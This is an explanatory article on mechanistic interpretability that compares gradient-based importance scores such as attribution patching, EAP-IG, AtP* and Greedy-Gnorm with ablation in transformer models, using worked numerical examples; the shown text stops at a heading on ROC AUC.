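# Gradient norms and ablation readouts as predictors of which model components matter

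## Components, behaviours and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine-learning research that explains a trained neural network's outputs by its internal parts. Researchers typically pick one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence with the right name, and ask which parts produce it. The direct test is ablation, which means replacing a part's output with an uninformative value, running the network again, and measuring how the behaviour changes. Each part needs its own run, and large models have thousands to billions of parts, so researchers often use gradients to predict which ablations would have an effect. A gradient is the rate at which one number, such as the network's prediction error, changes when some quantity inside the network changes slightly. A single computation gives the gradients for every part. The size of a part's gradient (the gradient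 norm) serves as a quick score of its importance, though it sometimes predicts the effect of ablation well and sometimes very badly.

A component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately. Components include attention heads, MLP layers, single neurons and learned features, which are patterns that an auxiliary network has extracted from the model's activations.

### The residual stream, attention heads and MLP layers

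Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers pass information to each other only through it.

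A layer reads from the stream by multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix of learned weights, which picks out some of the information in it. The layer writes by adding a vector to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus the vectors added by earlier layers.

An attention head moves information between token positions. For each token it computes three vectors from the stream, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to produce a row of weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at the current position. The query and key matrices therefore determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information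 is moved. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can remove one head without changing the outputs of the others in that layer.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows the heads in each block. It processes each position separately, passing the stream through a wide row of neurons that each apply a fixed non-linear function, then adding the output back to the stream. After the last block, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix to get a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

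A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it, so every later layer can read it. Removing a head changes the model's output directly, because the head's contribution is missing, and indirectly, because the inputs to later layers change.

### One behaviour: indirect object identification

The standard worked example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that mention two people. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should supply "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object, John is the subject, and the right answer is the name that appears only once.

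Measuring a behaviour requires a single number, called the behaviour metric. For IOI, the usual metric is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. Suppose the right answer, "Mary", gets a logit of 16.00 and the wrong answer, "John", gets 12.44. The logit difference is 3.56, which is also the average that Wang and colleagues measured over 100,000 such sentences. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to e raised to the difference of their logits, so "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". If removing a head changed the logits to 14.50 and 12.90, the logit difference would fall to 1.60, a 55 percent reduction.

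The probability of "Mary", which averaged 49 percent, could also serve as a metric, but it falls whenever a third word becomes more likely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommended the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that make the right answer less likely.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, both numbered from zero.

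| Role | Heads | Work on the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copied information to produce the same position signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, lower the name movers' attention to "John" |
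| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the logit of "Mary" mainly when the name movers are missing |

The early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, the S-inhibition heads pass this information to the last position, and the name movers copy the remaining name. It is unclear why two heads make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge the prediction to limit the loss when the model is wrong.

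### Four ways to remove a component

Ablation replaces a component's output with another value, and four choices are common. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions, found by a short optimisation run.

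None of these values depends on the current input, so none carries information about it, but they differ in their other effects on the model. For example, later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation removes along with the information. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name is the right answer, so an ablated head's output still indicated that a name was present but not which one. The choice of value can change the size of a measured effect severalfold.

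Patching is closely related to ablation. It replaces a component's output with the same component's output on one chosen prompt, usually the original prompt with a single detail changed.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if supplying its normal output restores the behaviour. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, copying a component's output from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests necessity, and copying its clean output into a corrupted run tests sufficiency.

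Corrupting a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run can give different results. Suppose component C gives the right output only if components A and B are both correct. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong. Now suppose C needs only one of them. Corrupting A has no effect, because B is still correct, but restoring A alone recovers the behaviour. A researcher who ran only one kind of test would find A in one of these circuits and miss it in the other.

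Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, turned both ideas into percentages. Their task is subject-verb agreement: after "The key to the cabinet" the model should favour "is" over "are", and after "The keys to the cabinet" the reverse. Write G for the logit difference between "is" and "are" on the singular sentence, and G′ for the same difference on the plural sentence, where it should be negative. Then:

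necessity = (G − G after mean-ablating the component) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after inserting the component's output from the plural sentence) / (G − G′)

Suppose G = 3.5 and G′ = −3.5, close to the average gap of 3.48 at the end of training in Pythia-1B, the larger model Yao and colleagues studied. If an intervention leaves a difference of 0.7, necessity is 2.8/3.5, or 80 percent, but sufficiency is only 2.8/7, or 40 percent. At full necessity the difference is zero, so the model favours neither verb. At full sufficiency it is −3.5, so the model favours the wrong verb as strongly as it had favoured the right one. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal.

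Researchers also call a circuit sufficient when it performs the task with all other components ablated. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the IOI circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, retaining 87 percent of the performance. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applies a similar test to single predictions. A search found small sets, typically eight components out of 46,080, that reproduced the model's next token. Across 115 predictions, eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight with the largest individual contributions did so 7 percent of the time. This is a problem for any method that ranks components individually and keeps the highest-ranked ones, as most gradient methods do.

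### What ablation costs

In a model with 1,000 attention heads, ablating each head in turn takes 1,001 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) per prompt, including one for the intact model. Pythia-2.8B is about this size, with 1,024 heads by the count in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). Results from a single prompt prove little. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used 1,000 examples per task to extract their circuits. With that many examples, the sweep takes 1,001,000 forward passes.

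Gradients avoid the sweep because a single backward pass, run after one forward pass, computes the derivative of the behaviour metric with respect to every head's output and every weight. The backward pass starts from the metric and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, using the derivatives at each layer to compute those at the layer below. For 1,000 examples, this requires 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. Even if a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the total is about 0.3 percent of the compute for the sweep.

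The gap widens with finer components. Each model that Li and Subramani studied has between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted each neuron at each token as a separate component, which gave 2.7 billion components for a 70-billion-parameter model on a 1,024-token prompt. The gap widens further for combinations of components. The 1,000-head model has 499,500 pairs of heads, and pairs matter if one head can compensate for the loss of another.

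Using gradients saves computation, but a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change from the model's current state, and ablation is a large change, so the gradient may mispredict its effect. Li and Janson objected to gradient measures of importance for this reason. To limit the risk, Kramár and colleagues ranked components by attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the change that a patch would make to the component's output, and then ran real patches from the top of the list down. Yao and colleagues likewise used their gradient-based scores to generate hypotheses and tested the candidates by intervention.

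### Functional and inert components

A component is functional for a behaviour if removing it, alone or together with its backups, changes the behaviour more than removing matched random components does. If neither removal does so on the inputs tested, the component is inert.

Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so ablating a circuit is compared with ablating random components. To measure necessity, Li and Subramani took the model's accuracy with a random set of components removed, subtracted its accuracy with the circuit removed, and divided the difference by the intact model's accuracy. The random set had the same number of heads and MLP layers as the circuit. If the intact model scored 90 percent, the randomly ablated one 80 and the one without its circuit 35, necessity would be (80 − 35)/90, or 50 percent. A stricter comparison also draws the random components from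 the same layers as the circuit.

The definition includes backups because removing one component at a time can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because the backup heads made up most of the loss. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to sort sequences of numbers and found a group of high-gradient components. Removing these separately lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

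Calling a component "functional" means only that a behaviour depends on it; what the component does remains open. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts singing, but permanently lesioning the same region causes a deficit that later disappears. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate deficit is a poor guide to what the region itself does.

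A component can be active without being functional, so its function has to be tested by removing it. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, did this by ablating groups of heads and comparing the damage with that from ablating random groups of the same size. At one point in training, a group of previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern, yet the damage from ablating them did not stand out from that of the random groups. Heads can be active together because they share an input. Conversely, in two models, heads that attend to the start of the text mattered about two billion training tokens before their attention pattern formed.

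Being able to read information from a component also does not settle whether the component matters. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a model's internal activity. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and found the learned features that it weighted most heavily. Some of these features also had a steep gradient for the model's True/False answer. Ablating 16 features that met both criteria flipped 13 percent of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 percent. Equal numbers of features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6 percent, and random features flipped 1 percent. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but much less than their weight in the probe suggests. The gradient helped to pick out the features that mattered, though the gap was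 narrower in a repeat over five random seeds, at 10.5 against 5.9 percent.

A large weight-gradient norm does not prove that a component matters. A head's attention pattern depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, so multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) showed that the gradient norm for the query weights then falls to a tenth and the one for the key weights grows tenfold. A large enough factor could give an inert head the largest weight-gradient norm in the model, provided its gradient is not exactly zero. The rescaling would not change the effect of ablating the head or the gradient with respect to the head's output, so a gradient score means little until one knows which derivative it uses.

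## Gradient scores and what each one estimates

Researchers use five main gradient scores. They differ in whether they take the derivative with respect to a component's weights, its output, or a switch placed on the output, and in what they multiply the derivative by. In the formulas below, L is the loss (the model's prediction error on an input), M is the behaviour metric, W is a component's weight matrix and a is the component's output vector. Each score can use either L or M.

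### The norm of the weight gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to W is a matrix G of the same shape as W, with one entry per weight. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

weight-gradient norm = ‖∂L/∂W‖ = √(sum of G_ij²)

If each weight changes by a small amount ΔW_ij, the loss changes by about the sum of G_ij × ΔW_ij. The most harmful small change is proportional to G, and the norm measures how much it raises the loss per unit of its size. Deleting the weights is the change ΔW = −W, and its first-order estimate is minus the sum of G_ij × W_ij, in which positive and negative terms can cancel. Ye, who scored the sorting models by gradient norm, acknowledges that the norm reflects sensitivity to the weights and not the component's contribution to the output.

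Training drives the weight gradient towards zero. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient averaged over the training data is zero for every weight, in essential and useless components alike. Any signal then comes from variation between examples or from new kinds of input, so the order of averaging matters. If one example gives a weight a gradient of +2 and another gives −2, the norm of the average is 0 but the average of the norms is 2. Ye computed one gradient per batch of sequences, all longer than those in training, and averaged the norms over 50 batches:

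score of component i = average over batches of ‖∂L/∂W_i‖ / √N_i

Here N_i is the number of weights in the component. Without that division, large matrices would score highly because of their size alone. In Ye's models, an MLP matrix (128 × 512) has 16 times as many entries as an attention matrix (128 × 32), so its norm would be four times as large if the entries were equally large. Ye also left out the query and key matrices so that changes in where a head attends would not confound the score.

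A head's query, key and value matrices do not necessarily contribute equally to a score that combines them. *Optimal Hydra* (2026), a paper on training language models across separate devices, discusses a score that sums the squared gradient entries of all three matrices, and reports that the value term dominates the sum. One head ranked as important on its query and key gradients but unimportant on the total, because its value gradient was small.

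### The norm of the output gradient

The second score differentiates with respect to what the component produces:

output-gradient norm = ‖∂M/∂a‖

The gradient norm measures how fast the metric changes when a component's output moves in the most influential direction. All the attention heads in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, so the same change to any head's output has the same effect on later layers. At each token position, the gradient with respect to the vector that a head adds to the stream is therefore identical for every head in the layer, and so is its norm. In GPT-2 small, the score can distinguish the 12 layers but not the 12 heads within a layer.

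Measuring each head's output before its output matrix can give each head a different value. Those values depend on the output matrix and the layer's shared gradient, but still not on what the head computed for the input.

### The mask gradient, or gradient times activation

Pruning research supplied a score that does depend on the head's output. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wanted to remove attention heads from translation and text-classification models without testing every combination. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξ, which is 1 when the head is present and 0 when it is removed, and scored the head by the derivative of the loss with respect to ξ:

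I = average over inputs of |∂L/∂ξ|

The chain rule turns this into a formula that needs no mask. With the mask in place the head outputs ξa, so raising ξ slightly changes each entry of the output in proportion to the corresponding entry of a. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

∂L/∂ξ = a · ∂L/∂a

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and summing. The mask gradient and "gradient times activation" are thus the same number. For example, if a head outputs (2, −1) and the loss gradient is (0.3, 0.5), the mask gradient is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, although the gradient's norm is 0.58. The two entries nearly cancel, so the estimate is that zero-ablating this head, which moves ξ from 1 to 0, would lower the loss by only 0.1.

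Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because large positive and negative contributions from different inputs would otherwise cancel out. It also makes the score estimate the average size of a head's effect on the loss, regardless of direction. If removing a head raised the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lowered it by 1 on the other half, the average effect would be zero but the score would be 1. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) justifies pruning by this score with an upper bound on the increase in loss. The first-order part of the bound is the sum of the removed heads' scores, so removing the lowest-scoring heads keeps that part small. A second part grows with the square of the change and depends on the size of the heads' outputs and output matrices.

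The score takes one forward and one backward pass per input, and researchers have applied it to much larger models. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, used it to rank the 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter language model. They judged it infeasible to remove the heads one at a time, but they did remove the model's 64 MLP layers one at a time. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) recomputes the score at every training epoch for models that learn from tables.

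### Attribution patching as a first-order Taylor expansion

Gradient times activation estimates only zero ablation. Attribution patching extends the same idea to any replacement value. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one component's output, with everything later in the model recomputed. A patch or ablation replaces a with a new value a′. Write δ = a′ − a for the change. The Taylor expansion of M around a is

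M(a + δ) = M(a) + δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as a moves. Dropping everything after the gradient term gives the attribution-patching estimate of the effect:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Setting a′ = 0 gives −a · ∂M/∂a, which is gradient times activation with its sign reversed. Setting a′ to the component's average output estimates the effect of mean ablation, and setting it to the output on a corrupted prompt estimates the effect of a patch. Suppose the head from the earlier example outputs (2, −1) on the clean prompt and (1, 1) on the corrupted one, so δ = (−1, 2). With the gradient (0.3, 0.5), the estimated change in M is −0.3 + 1.0 = 0.7.

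Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method to interpretability. It takes a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass on the run that the patch would modify. Nanda started from the corrupted prompt and estimated the effect of restoring clean outputs, while Kramár and colleagues started from the clean prompt. After these three passes, scoring any component takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that the method takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching each head at each position.

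The estimate is linear, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores and doesn't account for interactions between them. If two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other, the estimate for removing both is still the sum of two small scores, even if removing both has a large effect.

The same calculation works for edges, the connections from one component u to a later component v. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, called this edge attribution patching (EAP):

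score(u → v) = (a_u′ − a_u) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

For an edge from component u to component v, edge attribution patching (EAP) takes the gradient at v's input, so the score estimates only the part of u's influence that passes directly into v. EAP ranks the edges by the absolute value of this score, averaged over prompt pairs, and keeps the top k as the circuit. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges separately takes one forward pass per edge for each prompt pair, while EAP takes three passes in total.

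The error comes from the dropped terms, and the leading one, ½ δᵀHδ, grows with the square of the change, while the estimate grows in proportion to it. This fits Nanda's experience that the approximation is decent for small pieces, such as a single head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. For one badly estimated edge, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The metric's curve flattened along the way, so the linear estimate, which uses the slope at the clean end, was too large.

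*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses the leading error term, ½ δᵀHδ, as a warning signal. Its reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the attribution-patching estimate, and its corrected estimate adds the term back. Suppose M = a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 3, so the true change is 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the corrected estimate is 8. The reliability score is 4/4 = 1, meaning that the neglected term is as large as the estimate. The correction needs a Hessian-vector product for each component, which takes a few passes, so it makes sense only for components already singled out by a test that needs less compute.

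### What a bare norm leaves out

The attribution-patching estimate is a dot product, so it equals

‖δ‖ × ‖∂M/∂a‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change in the component's output and the gradient. A bare output-gradient norm keeps only the middle factor. It drops the sign, so it cannot tell a head that raises the right answer's logit, such as a name mover in the IOI circuit, from one that lowers it. It also drops how far the output would move and whether it would move along the gradient or at right angles to it. A component can have a steep gradient in a direction in which its output never varies.

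Two toy models show that these omissions are a separate problem from the limits of a first-order estimate. In the first, a component outputs a single number a and the model outputs min(a, 1). Suppose a = 3. The model outputs 1, and small changes to a don't affect this, so the gradient is zero. Setting a to 0, however, reduces the output from 1 to 0. The gradient norm is zero, gradient times activation is 3 × 0 = 0, and attribution patching gives −3 × 0 = 0. The second derivative at a = 3 is also zero, so the second-order correction does not help. Any score that depends only on derivatives at the current point misses this component.

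In the second example, the model's output is 10a, and a = 0.5 on every input. The gradient norm is 10, which ranks this component above almost anything else, but mean ablation changes nothing because the average activation is also 0.5. Attribution patching correctly predicts this, since (0.5 − 0.5) × 10 = 0. Gradient times activation gives 0.5 × 10 = 5, which correctly predicts the effect of zero ablation, a drop in output from 5 to 0. The component supplies a constant that the output depends on, but it carries no information about the input. Whether it counts as important depends on the type of ablation, and a gradient score can only predict an ablation's effect if it uses the same replacement value.

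Multiplying by δ therefore solves the second problem at almost no cost. The first requires gradients from somewhere other than the starting point.

### Integrated gradients and EAP-IG

Integrated gradients makes the first-order estimate exact by using the average gradient along the straight line from a to a′. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, δ times this average equals the change in M. In the toy model min(a, 1), moving a from 3 to 0 gives a gradient of 0 for the first two-thirds of the path and 1 for the last third. The average is 1/3, so the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, the true effect.

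Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings (the input vectors) of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, run the model forwards and backwards on each blend, and use the average gradient in the EAP formula:

score(u → v) = (a_u′ − a_u) · average over n blends of ∂L/∂(input of v)

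Five blends were enough in their tests. Blending also makes new metrics usable, including the popular Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. On an unpatched clean run, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and plain attribution patching gives every component a score of zero, but on blended inputs the gradient is not zero.

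With so few samples, the estimate depends on where the gradients are taken. If the first toy model's a moves in a straight line, Hanna and colleagues' formula with five samples takes gradients at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Only the first lies below 1, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimated effect is −0.6. Li and Subramani start at the fully corrupted input and stop one step short of the clean one, which gives −1.2. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoint of each interval. That also gives −1.2 here, but for smooth functions its error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, while the error from sampling at either end shrinks only in proportion to the number of steps. Using midpoints requires no extra computation.

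EAP-IG loses the exactness of the theorem even with unlimited steps, because it interpolates in a straight line between input embeddings, and the activations of a component deep in the model generally don't follow a straight line as the input does. A variant interpolates the components' activations directly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the two methods EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations, and notes that the second has to interpolate each layer separately, so the computation it needs grows with the model's depth.

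### EAP-GP: bending the path

Even with blending, some of the sampled gradients can contribute almost nothing. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, followed one edge on the IOI task and found that the gradient stayed near zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. They call such stretches saturation regions. Their method, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model:

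1. Start at the clean activation.
2. Measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation.
3. Take the gradient of that distance with respect to the activation, divide it by its own norm, and step in the opposite direction, which brings the output closer to the corrupted one as fast as possible.
4. Repeat for five steps, average the gradients of the loss at the points visited, and multiply the average by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

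The path is meant to avoid flat regions by always heading where the output is changing. But dividing a gradient by its norm gives a step of length one whatever the remaining distance, so the rule doesn't ensure that the path ends at the corrupted activation. Multiplying the average gradient by the overall difference is also exact only for a straight path. On a bent path, each gradient has to be multiplied by the direction of its own step. EAP-GP is therefore a heuristic, and the case for it is empirical. Its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than those of EAP-IG on six tasks. In some cases, taking more than five steps made the circuits worse, which would be surprising if the score were converging on an exact value.

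### AtP*: two specific failures

Kramár and colleagues asked which components attribution patching misses. They worried more about missed components than about false positives, because running actual patches on the top-ranked components exposes false positives, while low-ranked components are never tested. They found two kinds of miss and developed a method, AtP*, with a fix for each.

The first is the min(a, 1) problem in a real component, the softmax that produces attention weights. When only one key changes, the attention weight on that token is an S-shaped function of the match between key and query, flat at both ends. Suppose the match score drops from 6 on the clean prompt to −2 on the corrupted one. The weight then falls by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate for a change of −8 is a fall of 0.02, about 45 times too small.

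The repair recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched key or query, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them, so the linear approximation starts after the softmax. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes. It does not address saturation elsewhere in the model, although Kramár and colleagues reduce saturation from one other source by measuring each neuron after its non-linear function instead of before.

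The second kind of miss happens when a component's direct effect on the output and its downstream effect through later layers mostly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the downstream effect is −9, for a true total of +1. If the gradient overstates the downstream effect by 10 percent, at −9.9, the estimated total is +0.1, ten times too small, and the component drops down the ranking.

The fix, GradDrop, runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole downstream effect in the example above runs through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 1. It equals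 the true effect only by coincidence, but it puts the component back near the top of the list. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation usually depends on the particular prompt pair.

To check for important components still missing from the top-ranked group, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components outside it. They then compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that do not, which gives a statistical upper limit on how large a missed component's effect could be.

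For one prompt, or one pair where the method needs two, the costs in GPT-2 small are roughly as follows.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-gradient norm, output-gradient norm or mask gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching or EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, five blends | 6 or 7 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients on activations, five steps | about 60 | about 60 |
| EAP-GP, five steps | about 10 | about 10 |
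| AtP* without GradDrop | under 4 | 1 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | under 4 | 13 |
| Patching every head | 146 | 0 |
| Patching every edge | 32,493 | 0 |

Reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation GradDrop needs. Pass counts are only a rough guide to running time. On the IOI task, Zhang, Dong and colleagues measured 12.6 seconds for EAP, 49.7 for EAP-IG and 232.5 for EAP-GP. EAP-GP therefore took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, though its extra passes would suggest only twice as long.

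### Greedy-Gnorm: recomputing the norms after each removal

All these scores describe the intact model, but removing a component changes the gradients of the others. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, published a pruning method in February 2026 that updates its scores as it goes. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current model on a set of held-out sentences. For each sentence, compute the length (Euclidean norm) of the model's output vector, for example its logits, and take the gradient of that length with respect to each head's query, key and value weights.
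2. Compute the norm of each gradient matrix and average it over the sentences, which gives three numbers per head.
3. Multiply the three numbers to get the head's score.
4. Delete the head with the lowest score, along with its weights.
5. Measure the model's accuracy and return to step 1.

The rounds continue until no heads are left, which yields a complete ranking, or until accuracy starts to fall sharply.

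A small example shows why recomputing the gradients can help. Let the output be min(a + b, 1), with two heads contributing a = b = 0.8. The sum is 1.6, so both gradients are zero and a one-time ranking would discard both heads, leaving an output of 0. If the method removes only a and then recomputes, the output is 0.8 and the gradient for b is 1, so the method ranks b high and keeps it.

Greedy-Gnorm runs one scoring round per head. A 144-head model therefore needs 144 forward passes and 144 backward passes for each batch of held-out data, while a score computed once needs one of each. Greedy ablation, which tests removing each remaining head at every round, would take 10,440 forward passes per batch, or about 24 times as much compute as Greedy-Gnorm.

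Because the score multiplies the three norms, one tiny factor can make the whole score tiny. If a head always attends firmly to the previous token, its softmax is saturated, so its query and key gradients are close to zero. The head then gets a low score, however much the model relies on the information it copies. *Optimal Hydra* discusses a sum that would not have this problem. The length of the output vector is also an odd target. Logits of (3, 4) and (4, 3) favour different answers but have the same length, 5, so a head that decides between them could have little effect on the length. Guo and Sheridan note that any differentiable quantity, including the task loss, could be used instead.

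They pruned BERT, a text-classification model, to about a fifth of its attention heads, and its accuracy fell from 96.82 to 90.08 percent. They compared the method with removing heads at random, with ranking heads by how spread out their attention is, and with reversed versions of the rankings. They did not compare it with the same gradient score computed only once, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from recomputing the score.

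### Spectral circuit analysis: patterns across gradients

Attribution patching and its corrected versions need a corrupted prompt to define δ, and the choice of that prompt affects which circuit they find. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes spectral circuit analysis, which doesn't need a corrupted prompt. It returns to weight gradients but looks for patterns that recur across many prompts.

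The method starts with 100 example prompts per task, each in five paraphrases. It computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the weights for each paraphrase, then averages over the five paraphrases of each example to reduce variation due to wording. It groups the weights in each layer into two blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP. For each block, it makes the 100 averaged gradients the columns of a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which gives perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the gradients' total squared size lies along each. The method keeps the fewest directions that together account for 95 percent of that total.

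Each component's score is then the product of two numbers:

score = consistency of the block × component's share of the kept directions

The method computes the consistency by scaling each example's gradient for the block to length one, averaging the scaled gradients and taking the length of the average. The consistency is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel. To compute the share, the method sums the squares of the component's entries in the kept directions and divides by the component's number of weights.

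Suppose a block has two components of one weight each, and the gradients on two examples are (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). Their average is (0, 0.1), so the first component appears to have no gradient. But 99 percent of the squared size lies along the first component's axis, so the decomposition keeps only that direction and gives the first component the entire share. The first component now ranks above its neighbour. However, the consistency is only about 0.1 because the two gradients nearly oppose each other, so cancellation still makes the whole block rank low against blocks with steadier gradients.

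Multiplying every gradient in a block by ten would leave both factors in the formula unchanged, so the score does not reflect how large the block's gradients are. The kept directions also count equally, whether they hold 60 percent of the squared size or 5 percent. Spectral circuit analysis is therefore not a gradient norm in the usual sense. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it ranked heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, while ranking by the plain size of the same gradients did little better than a random order.

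The method needs 500 forward and 500 backward passes per task. EAP-IG with five blends would use about the same number of backward passes for 100 prompt pairs, so the method saves work on prompt design but not computation. It also still needs some contrast, because a task loss based on the logit difference requires choosing a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M, and they say the influence of several settings, including the choice of paraphrases and the 95 percent threshold, needs more study.

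## Grading a score with AUC, rank correlation and ablation curves

A researcher can test a gradient score on a small enough model by ablating every component, one at a time, and comparing the damage with the score's ranking. The table shows made-up results for eight heads, ordered from largest to smallest gradient norm.

| Rank by gradient norm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
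| Fall in logit difference after ablation | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

A threshold turns the measured falls into labels. If a head counts as functional when its fall is 0.20 or more, heads 1, 2 and 6 are functional and the other five are inert. Matched random removals are a sensible guide for choosing the threshold.

### ROC AUC

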